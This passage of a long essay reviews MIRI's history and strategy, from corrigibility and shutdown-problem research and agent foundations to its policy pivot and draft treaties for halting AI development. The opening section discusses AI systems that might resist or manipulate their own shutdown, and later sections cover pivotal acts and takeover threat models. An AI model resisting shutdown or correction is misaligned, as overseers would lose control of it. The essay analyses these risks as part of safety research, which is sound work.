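Some philosophers propose an agent that has no preference between a shorter and a longer life, which is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever pays a dollar more, but someone who cannot rank them may still have no preference if one pays a dollar more. Similarly, an AI that could not rank shutting down now against shutting down later would not give anything up to change the date. Designers would not need a finely adjusted score, but they would still have to make sure that the AI's successors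 had the same gap in their preferences.

Another approach ranks safety above performance, so the AI considers how well it does its task only when its options are equally safe. This prevents the trade in the machinery example, where saving a minute outweighed any disaster. But the AI would again check its button forever unless someone defined what counts as safe enough. Researchers have also proved that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary altered AI will remain safe, though they can check some systems over a limited period. People might therefore be able to supervise a bounded task, but they could not get a safety guarantee for a machine that changes itself indefinitely.

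### Ideal agents and trained networks

The most common objection to this programme is that it concerns machines nobody is building. An engineer who found a perfect U for the shutdown problem could not install it in a large language model, because the model has no separate component that holds its utility function. Nobody knows how to tell which proof system, if any, such a model relies on, either.

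In Open Philanthropy's October 2013 *conversation about MIRI strategy*, a participant speaking for MIRI said the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He added that someone who cared about safety from the start would build something very different. In July 2016, MIRI announced that it would spend about half of its research time on its second agenda, which dealt with machine learning.

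A reader who liked the 2014 agenda raised a related doubt in the comments on *MIRI's technical research agenda*. He didn't think anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the machines existed. In his own work, even a primitive prototype had greatly helped him think about safety, so he expected safety and capability to develop together.

Soares and Fallenstein answered objections like these with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows from the one before, while a chess position does not dictate the next move. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but once people understood the ideal player, they could judge practical shortcuts by how closely those shortcuts approximated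 it. MIRI hoped to find a similar idealized description of intelligence in general.

Shannon's ideal helped because programmers built their machines around it. The builders of language models trained networks and kept what worked, rather than starting from a theory of ideal reasoning and approximating it. Soares and Fallenstein had allowed for this in 2014, when they wrote that systems built from poorly understood heuristics might reach superintelligence, but would then be unlikely to share human interests. The success of trained networks therefore doesn't refute their argument that safety needs theory. Their own theory is much harder to apply to such networks, though, because it gives engineers standards for good reasoning but no way to find out whether a network meets them.

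How much the toy problems matter now depends on whether trained systems behave like agents that maximise something. If they do, even roughly, the shutdown problem describes a real pressure on them, however their goals are represented internally. The problem is much less urgent if trained systems keep their habits of obedience as they become more capable, instead of developing a consistent goal. The theorems do not settle which will happen, because each assumes an agent that already maximises expected utility or acts on proofs. Soares and colleagues expected the eventual framework for corrigible reasoning to look nothing like theirs.

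The complaint that progress was slow is easier to assess. Logical induction solved much of a problem that philosophers and mathematicians had discussed since at least 1950, but produced nothing an engineer could use. Twelve years passed between Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's crude treatment of probabilities and a sketch of basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. No attempt at MIRI's workshops solved the shutdown problem, which MIRI had chosen as a small and simple part of corrigibility.

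## MIRI's move from research to communications and policy

For years, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its theoretical research was to hire more of an unusual kind of mathematician. In 2017 it began a new programme that good software engineers could also work on. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described the programme's aims but gave almost no technical details. MIRI's researchers wanted to replace gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly making small changes to their numbers, with a method designed from the start to be transparent and easier to align. They also wanted to build parts of a thinking system whose workings people could follow, and to test some alignment problems in software. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

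They did not expect the new methods to compete with ordinary machine learning. Soares called the purpose "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity, which confused him at ten, as it had confused the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he could think about it clearly because later mathematicians had worked out the concepts. He wanted AI developers to inherit equally clear ideas of what it means to aim a powerful machine at a goal. The programme seemed to be going well, and Soares reported that along the way he had come across a solution to the original tiling problem, the question of how an agent can approve successors built like itself.

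### Research behind closed doors

In 2018 MIRI also made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because publication would make AI safer in a specific way.

Soares's reasons included the time it took to write for outsiders and his view that half-formed ideas were of little use to them. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood electromagnetism by intuition long before James Clerk Maxwell put it into equations that other physicists could use.

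He also worried about helping people build more powerful AI. Some ideas make a system more reliable without making it more capable. Interval arithmetic, for example, replaces each number with an upper and a lower bound, which keeps track of errors but doesn't make the calculation faster. Other ideas could lead to more powerful AI, like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind it would find. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and they reported thinking more freely in meetings where everybody knew the discussion would stay private.

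Soares expected the policy to hurt MIRI by making it harder to attract researchers and donors and by reducing criticism from scientists elsewhere. He also said that MIRI was not trying to influence anyone. He thought most people working on AI safety were already doing some kind of outreach, and that MIRI was better at research.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep putting their main efforts into it. They had lost hope partly because progress was slow compared with how soon they expected AGI. Soares did not know whether the theory was wrong, the subject was too hard, or the team had gone about it badly. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others started looking for something new. MIRI's leaders did not become more optimistic about other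 people's approaches to alignment.

Because MIRI kept the research secret, nobody outside the organization could examine what had gone wrong. An outsider can conclude that a small, capable group spent about three years on an ambitious idea and didn't get far enough to continue. This is some evidence that alignment is hard, but it doesn't show whether a different group, or the same group with a different idea, would have done better.

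### Two years without a plan

During 2021 and 2022, MIRI looked for a more promising plan, continued some research on a smaller scale, and published its views on the danger from AI, including in Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote, "I don't actually see a way out through hard work alone". He suggested preparing for an unexpected development that would prove part of his thinking wrong.

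On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post announcing a new MIRI strategy called "Death with Dignity". He argued that humanity was very unlikely to survive, so people should aim to improve its chances even slightly, and could think of this as helping it die with more dignity. Because of the date, readers were unsure how much of the post was a joke. His despair was real, but the post was not MIRI's official strategy, and even someone who later defended MIRI's honesty called the post needlessly confusing.

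MIRI's leaders took a similar view in their more formal writing. They thought it would be a mistake to give up, or to make one optimistic assumption after another until a plan seemed to work. If a breakthrough came from an unexpected direction, people who had stayed realistic would be better placed to use it.

### New priorities in 2023

MIRI changed course in 2023 and explained the change the following January in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The update's author was Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive when Soares moved from that job to president. He listed MIRI's three objectives in this order:

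1. *Policy*: make it more likely that the major governments will agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it away from malicious or careless users.
2. *Communications*: explain the situation to a broad audience, mainly to support the policy objective.
3. *Research*: continue some work on alignment, along with research that would help with policy and communications.

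Bourgon expected communications and policy to matter more to MIRI than research, mainly because MIRI's leaders had become more doubtful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because governments had begun to look more willing to act.

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 started a much wider public discussion of AI. Some of MIRI's staff found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more capable than they had expected, which made them think that dangerous AI might need few further inventions. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for the time until AGI was nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person answered 52 years.

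The public was taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a forum in the US Senate where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to a doomsday scenario.

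Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely. His case for the change therefore depends on comparing small probabilities that no one can measure. The change is easier to defend as a bet by one institute than as advice for the whole field.

He also explained that an enforced international agreement was so obviously difficult that "until recently" MIRI had put much more hope in using aligned AI to stop others from building dangerous AI. He was describing a pivotal act, though he didn't use the phrase. A MIRI employee wrote in the comments that if AI were easy to use safely for concrete tasks such as nanotechnology, he would want somebody to use it to stop everyone else from destroying the world, and he would not give up any chance of that for a better chance of an agreement between governments. But he didn't expect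 a pivotal act to work, because he thought people were very unlikely to be able to control the first superintelligent systems. He did not mention Critch's worry that planning a pivotal act does harm.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, added her disagreement to the announcement. She accepted a short-term push for regulation but thought MIRI's greater strength was still research. She wanted more experiments, and technical work on safety standards that regulators could use. She also thought scientific advisers and AI company leaders needed strong technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones.

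### A blunt message and a short book

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, published a more detailed plan in May 2024. She wrote that MIRI's objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems worldwide. In case governments were not ready to do that, MIRI also asked them and the AI companies to prepare an "off-switch", a set of legal and technical arrangements that would let them stop dangerous projects later.

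The main audience was policymakers and their staff. Duleba expected ordinary politics to turn most AI laws into ineffective compromises, so she wanted legislators to understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI also had to reach legislators' advisers, especially those with national security experience, and the voters legislators want to please. She did not expect to win over a large majority of recognised AI experts and did not think it was necessary. But she wanted to keep talking to technical readers, because only they could hold MIRI's arguments to a high standard.

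Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and to save MIRI's credibility for when it mattered. She refused, writing that many organisations were already being diplomatic and that their staff often agreed with MIRI in private. She also thought that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that a watered-down message would never lead to measures as drastic as MIRI wanted.

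Her team planned to begin with material that would stay useful for years. More than a year before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared, the team was considering a new website, "a short, powerful book for general audiences", and a detailed online reference for the nuance and complexity that the book would have to leave out. So MIRI intended from the start to divide its material between a simple book and a much longer supplement.

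Duleba also wanted MIRI to depend less on Yudkowsky, whose time and energy already limited what it could do, and was looking for another spokesperson. The book's publicity in 2025 still relied heavily on Yudkowsky and Soares.

MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the communications strategy and mentioned the three projects in its first item. The next item summarised an essay in which Rob Bensinger argued that the United States should lead an alliance to halt progress towards superintelligence instead of racing to build it. The summary quoted the sentence "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", which later became the book's title.

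### Whether MIRI was the right institute for this

Many readers welcomed the change, including some who had wanted it for years. But one asked how confident MIRI was that an institute for foundational research could make a difference in politics. Another wondered whether people MIRI had hired for their technical knowledge would have the skills for the new work.

Duleba answered this kind of doubt in MIRI's communications strategy. She wrote that her advisers often assumed MIRI's staff were country bumpkins who didn't know how politics worked, but that the staff had considered the usual approach and rejected it. MIRI therefore chose its blunt style deliberately, though only results could show whether the choice was right. Duleba admitted that the staff were new to communications and policy and were very likely making some mistakes. She was hiring, but had trouble finding people who wrote well,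 used only valid arguments and shared MIRI's outlook. MIRI's charitable status limits how much political work it can do, so it cooperates with groups that are freer to campaign.

A second complaint was that MIRI would discourage people from working on alignment. One commenter on MIRI's strategy update wrote that its decision to give up had demoralised many motivated young people who might have solved the problem, and that a good way to prevent victory is to convince people it is impossible. Another, who had also found the decision demoralising, replied that MIRI should do what it believes will work and not pretend to have hope in order to "trick others into trying".

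That answer deals with MIRI's honesty, but MIRI could still be wrong about the prospects for research. A third commenter pointed out that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of whom shared the same background assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, and Einstein made rapid progress by dropping that assumption. The commenter suspected that MIRI was mistaking the limits of its own concepts for the limits of the subject, and wanted more people to try approaches unrelated to MIRI's. This is a good reason not to conclude from MIRI's failure that everyone else's research will fail, but not a reason to expect a breakthrough before somebody builds superintelligence.

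Wei Dai worried that MIRI could lose credibility if alignment research seemed to go well over the next few years. He thought most people would be unable to tell whether the progress was real and might stop listening to anyone associated with MIRI. In his view, MIRI had once been overconfident about solving alignment quickly and was now probably overconfident about how hard it was. He still supported a pause. He put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about one half, and thought that even if alignment succeeded, the chance of losing most of the future's value was about the same.

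A MIRI employee replied that the institute did not rely on a single claim. He said officials cannot easily check whether alignment is generations away, but they can check that nobody has solved it, that experts disagree about how to solve it, and that many leading researchers see a serious chance of failure. He would be much less keen on government intervention, though, if he expected a solution in time. Judging by Wei Dai's figures, MIRI does not need to be nearly so certain that a solution will come too late, because a 50% chance of disaster would justify extreme caution.

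Another critic, commenting on the MIRI communications strategy, thought the chance of human extinction from AI this century was below 20 per cent and understood several people at MIRI to put it above 80. He complained that MIRI wanted to shut down a whole field on the basis of analogies and informal arguments, without making predictions that people could test before the disaster. Defenders answered that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it, just as the climate in 2100 can be easier to predict than the weather in two months. Someone else pointed out that a climate forecast for 2100 usually comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand. MIRI's case would be easier to judge if it predicted a few of the steps along the way, though it doesn't have to predict them all.

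### The end of the Agent Foundations team

MIRI's theoretical research had continued throughout. The Agent Foundations team stayed about the same size after 2020, and MIRI did not try to expand it. The team included Scott Garrabrant, who led the work on logical induction.

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team would part ways with the institute at the end of the month and that its members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI, but as AI advanced they lost hope that this kind of work would produce significant results in the time available. Senior leaders considered changing the team's focus, or letting it operate independently with its own funding under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. They thanked the researchers for "stellar work".

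Demski, who was on the team, later said more bluntly that MIRI had eliminated it. The two accounts are compatible, since the researchers did carry on elsewhere, but his wording makes it clearer that the decision was MIRI's. MIRI itself says that its leaders considered the alternatives and chose the separation.

Some outsiders came to think the separation was for the best. One had drafted an open letter against the decision, because he thought the research might be needed if AI systems could one day help with it. After talking to the team, he decided its members would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, and began helping them find a legal sponsor. They had not yet agreed on a leader or a common agenda. Another outsider thought the separation would let MIRI say controversial things in public without making it harder for the researchers to raise money.

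Another reader asked why an institute that wanted a pause would stop supporting research that could benefit from the extra time. Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. He said its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it, though he was glad the work existed. He added that MIRI remained open to promising projects of any kind, whether or not their value depended on a pause, but gave no examples.

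The reader had found a weakness in MIRI's official explanation, which was that the research was too slow for the time available. A successful halt would provide much more time, and slow theoretical work would benefit most from it. The decision makes better sense if Soares and Yudkowsky doubted the approach itself, or doubted that present-day researchers could ever succeed with it. According to a footnote in MIRI's strategy update, both men believed that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence and should pursue cognitive enhancement first.

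### Governance research and the new budget

As its theoretical work shrank, MIRI launched a Technical Governance Team in 2024 to study how governments could control AI development in practice. By June the team had commented on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and on a proposal by four senators for reducing AI risks. In 2025 it published a research agenda about building an off-switch, took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI, and helped draft the international agreement that MIRI now recommends. The team studies questions such as whether inspectors could detect a large training run by monitoring computer chips.

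MIRI's spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020 and fell to $5.4 million in 2022, as it scaled back alignment research. In a year-end message in December 2024, MIRI said it expected to have spent $5.6 million that year and to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It did not run a formal fundraiser but asked for donations, partly to find out whether people who had paid for alignment research would also pay for communications and policy. A reader complained that the message contained hardly any details of what MIRI had done in 2024. A member of the communications team agreed that it was light on details and explained that most of the year had gone into hiring, moving to a larger office, and long projects it had not yet announced. She thought it reasonable for donors to wait.

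The book was one of those projects. MIRI wanted it to raise the alarm, and reported that several members of Congress had said it influenced their thinking, but said that nobody could yet tell how much action would follow. The book had cost more to produce and promote than it had earned. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and end the year with $10 million, having taken in very little new money. It then opened its first fundraiser in six years, asking for $6 million, including $1.6 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would give if other donors matched it.

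Its communications team then had about seven full-time members, including Yudkowsky and Soares. For 2026, MIRI planned to spend roughly $8 million, divided as follows:

| Purpose | Planned spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Communications and other outreach | $3.2 million |
| Research, including most governance work | $2.3 million |
| Operations | $2.6 million |

The research line is easy to misread because MIRI puts most of its governance work there. MIRI said it still supported "a small amount" of its own technical alignment research but did not describe any of it. There is no sign that it has restarted the agent foundations programme or the one it began in 2017.

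In 2026 MIRI planned to produce less new material and to help others use its existing material to reach their own audiences. It also wanted its governance researchers to turn broad proposals into specific laws that a sympathetic politician could introduce. In July 2026 MIRI still described this direction on its website, writing that its efforts had "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that its priority was to tell the world what needed to be done. It called for all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem, and it now leaves most of the work on that problem to others.

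## What the book proposes in their place

MIRI calls for AI development to stop everywhere, probably for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares make this demand in the book's thirteenth chapter, "Shut It Down". In *Resources for Chapter 13*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that a long worldwide ban on advanced AI is the only real path forward.

The book proposes making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, as Collier reports. The supplement's example of such a GPU is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that costs about $30,000. At the time of Collier's review, companies were training their best models on tens of thousands of GPUs. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* defends the low number on the grounds that a limit that is too low hampers the few people who would spend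 $270,000 on nine H100s for an interesting project, while one that is too high could let somebody kill everyone. It adds that nobody knows how large a data centre can get before it becomes dangerous.

They would also ban research that makes AI more efficient. Otherwise, people would need fewer and fewer chips for the same result, and somebody could eventually build a superintelligence on hardware too small for inspectors to notice.

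### How governments could stop everyone

The authors say they aren't experts in international law and offer their ideas as first drafts for others to criticise. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* starts with the supply of chips. A few companies make AI chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The authors think even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy this supply chain, so governments could stop production by supervising a handful of firms.

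Governments would also have to find the chips that already exist. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of them, and each chip uses about as much electricity as an American home. Satellites can spot the buildings and the power lines. A data centre that a state hid inside a mountain would still need power. The authors estimate that the diesel generators at Cheyenne Mountain, a US military bunker, could run about 10,000 advanced chips, burning roughly a tank truck of fuel a day.

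Research is harder to see than a building. The authors estimate that hundreds or low thousands of people have the necessary skills, and expect most of them to obey a law restricting it. Governments could require a licence to publish certain results. They could also pay researchers to do other work, as the United States did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Above all, the authors want world leaders to understand that a superintelligence would kill them and their families, since a government that believed this would have little reason to run a secret project. They see more danger in a government that is only partly convinced, because it might fear its rivals' superintelligence and still want its own.

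### The draft agreements

MIRI has published two drafts of an international agreement. The one in the supplement, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency modelled on the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would sit on the agency's fifteen-member council, and the other parties would elect the remaining ten. A simple majority of the council could order an inspection of a suspicious site. In an emergency, the agency's head could tighten the technical limits for thirty days without asking the council.

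MIRI's Technical Governance Team would give the main role to the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, makes them the first members of the governing council, which other powerful states could join later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced a pause elsewhere, that might gain a couple of years.

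Both drafts let people own up to 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside monitored sites. That costs about $500,000 and is twice the limit that the book treats as clearly safe. Scher and colleagues also limit training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
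| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |

Developers had already passed the upper limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. People could still use existing models and develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

The limit on chips supports the limit on training. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach the upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. But they would reach 10<sup>22</sup> in about two weeks, so their owner could secretly carry out a run that needed approval. A state with 10,000 H100s hidden under a mountain could pass the upper limit in about 56 hours, using two or three truckloads of diesel. The supplement's argument about fuel therefore works well against the months-long runs that produce the most advanced models, but is weak against a run just over the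 limit. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low, which leaves some margin for such cheating.

Governments would find chips by combining sales records, mandatory reports, data on electricity use, intelligence work and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would need ongoing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that report what a chip is doing. Inspectors would also check that approved runs used only familiar methods, because a new method would be evidence of forbidden research.

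Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think the agreement would fail without it. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and nobody would need permission to train it. Sudden advances could be worse. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computation.

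The coalition would first respond to violators with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If these failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project, but Scher and colleagues leave those means vague. The supplement's treaty would require members to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against projects in countries that had not joined. One of the supplement's notes compares the danger from a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Only members could buy AI chips, which *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* presents as an incentive to join.

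Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest several possible conditions for lifting them:

- Alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Governments can prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A cautious project, under worldwide monitoring, is ready to do the development.

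They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they would prepare for a much longer halt.

### What people would do with the time

Yudkowsky and Soares don't want the halt to be permanent. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they write that researchers would eventually find much more efficient methods, or somebody would get round the ban. They also want humanity's descendants to explore the stars, and think that holding civilisation at its present level forever would probably require draconian control. The best plan they can think of is to use the time to make some people far more intelligent, and then let them work on alignment.

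MIRI's 2024 strategy update already contained this idea. Bourgon wrote that regulators might find it hard to tell when AI had become safe enough to resume. He relayed Soares's suggestion that researchers work on enhancing human minds or copying human brains into software, because the risks were lower and success would be easier to recognise. He said people at MIRI varied in how hopeful they were about this. The book seems to leave the case for augmentation to the supplement, where the emphasis has moved from uploading brains to biotechnology.

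MIRI argues for augmentation because it thinks today's scientists cannot reliably tell a real solution from an appealing one. Alchemists, for example, believed they were close to making gold. Scientists in most fields can survive such mistakes and correct them when their ideas fail, but a mistake about a superintelligence could kill everybody. People one or two steps beyond Einstein might be so good at noticing when they were fooling themselves that their plans would work whenever they expected them to.

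This makes the governance team's conditions for ending the halt look doubtful. Scher and colleagues would accept expert consensus as a reason to resume, without requiring that any of the experts be enhanced. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about ordinary scientists, such a consensus could form around a method that doesn't work.

The plan would also take a long time. The book website's page for biotechnology researchers and funders lists ways to select or edit the genes of embryos, and more speculative ways to enhance adults. An enhanced embryo would need about twenty-five years to become a trained researcher, and MIRI expects the research to take years or decades more. If a halt could gain only a decade or two, as Steven Byrnes understands Yudkowsky to believe, embryo selection would be too slow and the plan would depend on the speculative methods for adults. MIRI admits it is very unsure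 whether any of this would work, and recommends looking into other options too.

*HIA and X-risk part 1*, a 2025 blog post, gives a quick argument for human intelligence augmentation. Hardly anyone thinks the world would be safer if people were less intelligent, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest, so more intelligence should help. That coincidence may not be so strange, because clever people also build dangerous AI, but a halt would address this worry while it lasted. MIRI also says augmentation cannot replace the halt, because even enhanced researchers probably could not solve alignment quickly enough during an arms race.

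Enhanced people could also become dangerous. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) describes a version of the plan in which repeated embryo selection produces people with IQs of 300 or more, in effect a successor species. One reader of the 2024 update worried that even the kindest uploaded person, after millions of years of subjective time, might wipe out everyone else by accident. MIRI replies that it wants to enhance people only modestly and slowly, and to choose people who are visibly altruistic and work in a well-designed institution. It accepts that people may reasonably fear a seizure of power. Modest enhancement makes the new researchers easier to trust but less certain to succeed where everyone else has failed.

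Supporters of the halt don't have to agree about any of this. MIRI would work with people who oppose augmentation and leave that argument until AI development had stopped.

### Whether the halt is a pivotal act

The halt takes over the job that MIRI once gave to a task AGI, but it would do that job very differently.

| | Pivotal act with a task AGI | The halt |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | End the acute risk period | Hold off the danger while people look for a way to end it |
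| Actor | The first project or projects with AGI | Governments, probably led by the United States and China |
| Means | Technology that the AI supplies | Inspections, chip controls, research bans, sanctions and perhaps force |
| Consent | None needed from rivals or the public | Consent of member governments, but not of states that stay out |
| Need for alignment | Before the act, at least for one bounded task | Before anyone builds a superintelligence, but not before the halt begins |
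| If it fails | The AI may kill everyone, or rivals may attack | The race resumes, perhaps in secret, or enforcement leads to war |

The need for alignment matters most to MIRI because its leaders stopped expecting anyone to align even a limited AI in time. Governments can close a data centre without understanding the systems inside it. A failed treaty may also have gained some years, whereas a task AGI could kill everyone if it fails. Scher and colleagues describe one failure that would cancel this advantage, in which leaders who suspect a secret project abroad decide to abandon the agreement and build a superintelligence themselves.

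In the discussion under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Oliver Habryka wrote that MIRI was still working on a pivotal act, "in the form of an international AI ban", perhaps followed by an augmentation programme. Jessica Taylor replied that when she was at MIRI, people there thought a pivotal act required an aligned task AGI.

Arbital defines a pivotal act as one that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition doesn't require an AI, so a ban could qualify, but only if it lasted until people had found a safe way forward. If it lapsed after ten years and the race resumed, it would only have delayed the outcome. Habryka's claim therefore depends on the augmentation he mentions, because a plan for what comes after the ban could make the delay decisive. Arbital lists a powerful world government, which a ban resembles, as a borderline case.

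Habryka added that he works on pivotal acts all day. But work towards a ban, such as an essay or a meeting with a senator, may make a treaty only slightly more likely, and Arbital's editors wrote their definition to exclude work that makes such a small difference. In the narrower sense that Taylor remembered, even the ban itself does not qualify, because governments would carry it out without an AGI.

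Yudkowsky used the narrower sense because, as he argued in 2021, if people could protect the world without AGI, they could do it already, and he knew of no way. Governments could have shut down the largest data centres in 2021 too, and MIRI says it would have been easier then than now. MIRI has since become more hopeful that governments might agree to a shutdown. It has also become less hopeful about the AI that was supposed to make their agreement unnecessary.

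### Objections and replies

Collier reports that more mainstream AI safety organisations think MIRI's policies can't be implemented and would wreck the world economy if they were.

There is good evidence that chips are hard to control. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites analysts' estimates that over a million of Nvidia's deliberately weakened chips have since reached China through grey markets. Huawei has allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement that the way to stop everyone without putting spyware on every computer is "by acting soon." Governments could cut off the supply at its source while so few companies can make the chips.

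That would stop new chips from reaching smugglers, who have so far been able to draw on factories working at full capacity, but it wouldn't affect the chips they already have. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on tracking down existing chips. They don't expect voluntary reporting to be enough, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that DeepSeek released a highly competitive model despite export controls on Chinese companies' computing power, by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. This supports MIRI's view that limits on chips will not work for long without limits on research, which are harder to enforce. It does not show that chip limits are useless, since training DeepSeek-R1 still took about four times the computing power that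 the proposed limit would allow.

Supporters of a halt often compare AI chips to uranium. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, a LessWrong post, objects that governments can control uranium without watching the people who use the electricity, whereas an AI chip is itself a general-purpose tool. Nobody has a technical way to block only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy. MIRI replies that ordinary people don't own these chips. That is true of H100s today, and inspectors in a few thousand buildings would not intrude on most people's lives. But it would no longer be true if better algorithms made home computers dangerous, and Scher and colleagues agree that monitoring those would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

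A related fear, raised in *AI pause will likely backfire* on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that a body strong enough to enforce a global pause could become a permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny, because perhaps one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence. This answer assumes that companies might succeed at alignment. MIRI expects them to fail, in which case nobody would control the superintelligence and the comparison is between a risk of tyranny and near-certain extinction.

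Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that most people would hardly notice a ban. They could keep using chatbots, which would just improve less often. This describes the effect on users but not on investors, and elsewhere in the supplement Yudkowsky and Soares say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division cannot be allowed to exist. Scher and colleagues are more open about the drawbacks. They list lost benefits from AI, losses for industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead, and the risk that inspectors will leak secrets.

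Collier's deeper complaint is that the chip limits follow from particular beliefs, such as that a single superintelligence will appear that no other system can monitor or counter. Researchers who expect gradual progress think that they can learn from each generation of AI at little risk, and that a halt would stop the work that could make AI safe.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody needs to share MIRI's certainty. Many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and governments impose strict rules on nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely. They also reject waiting for clearer evidence, because researchers can't predict when a dangerous ability will appear. They add that once such a system exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. A 10 per cent risk is enough to justify drastic action, but someone who accepts that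 figure could still prefer strict licensing or a joint international project if they thought either would remove most of the danger.

In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the joint project would need a ban everywhere else to give it time, and that a committee of alchemists can't make gold any better than one alchemist can. The alchemy comparison depends on how hard alignment is, so someone who thinks researchers are making real progress has little reason to accept it.

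### The halt as a political proposal in 2026

When Scher and colleagues presented their agreement at a conference in 2026, they conceded that governments lacked the will to adopt it. The full version (2025) therefore sets out smaller steps, beginning with transparency and measures to build trust. Bourgon similarly told Canadian members of parliament that the political will for an enforceable agreement was missing, but that countries should build the ability to stop so that they have the option later, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He added that building an "off-switch" would not itself shut down AI development.

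Public support for some kind of prohibition has grown. Tens of thousands of people signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, although its conditions for allowing development are looser than MIRI's. Campaigners disagree about what to ask for. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* (2026), Leahy and Alfour opposed a ban on new data centres in the United States, arguing that it would weaken the country economically and militarily while companies could still build dangerous AI abroad or in existing data centres. Their organisation, ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence itself.

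## Why the ideas were left out, and whether the argument needs them

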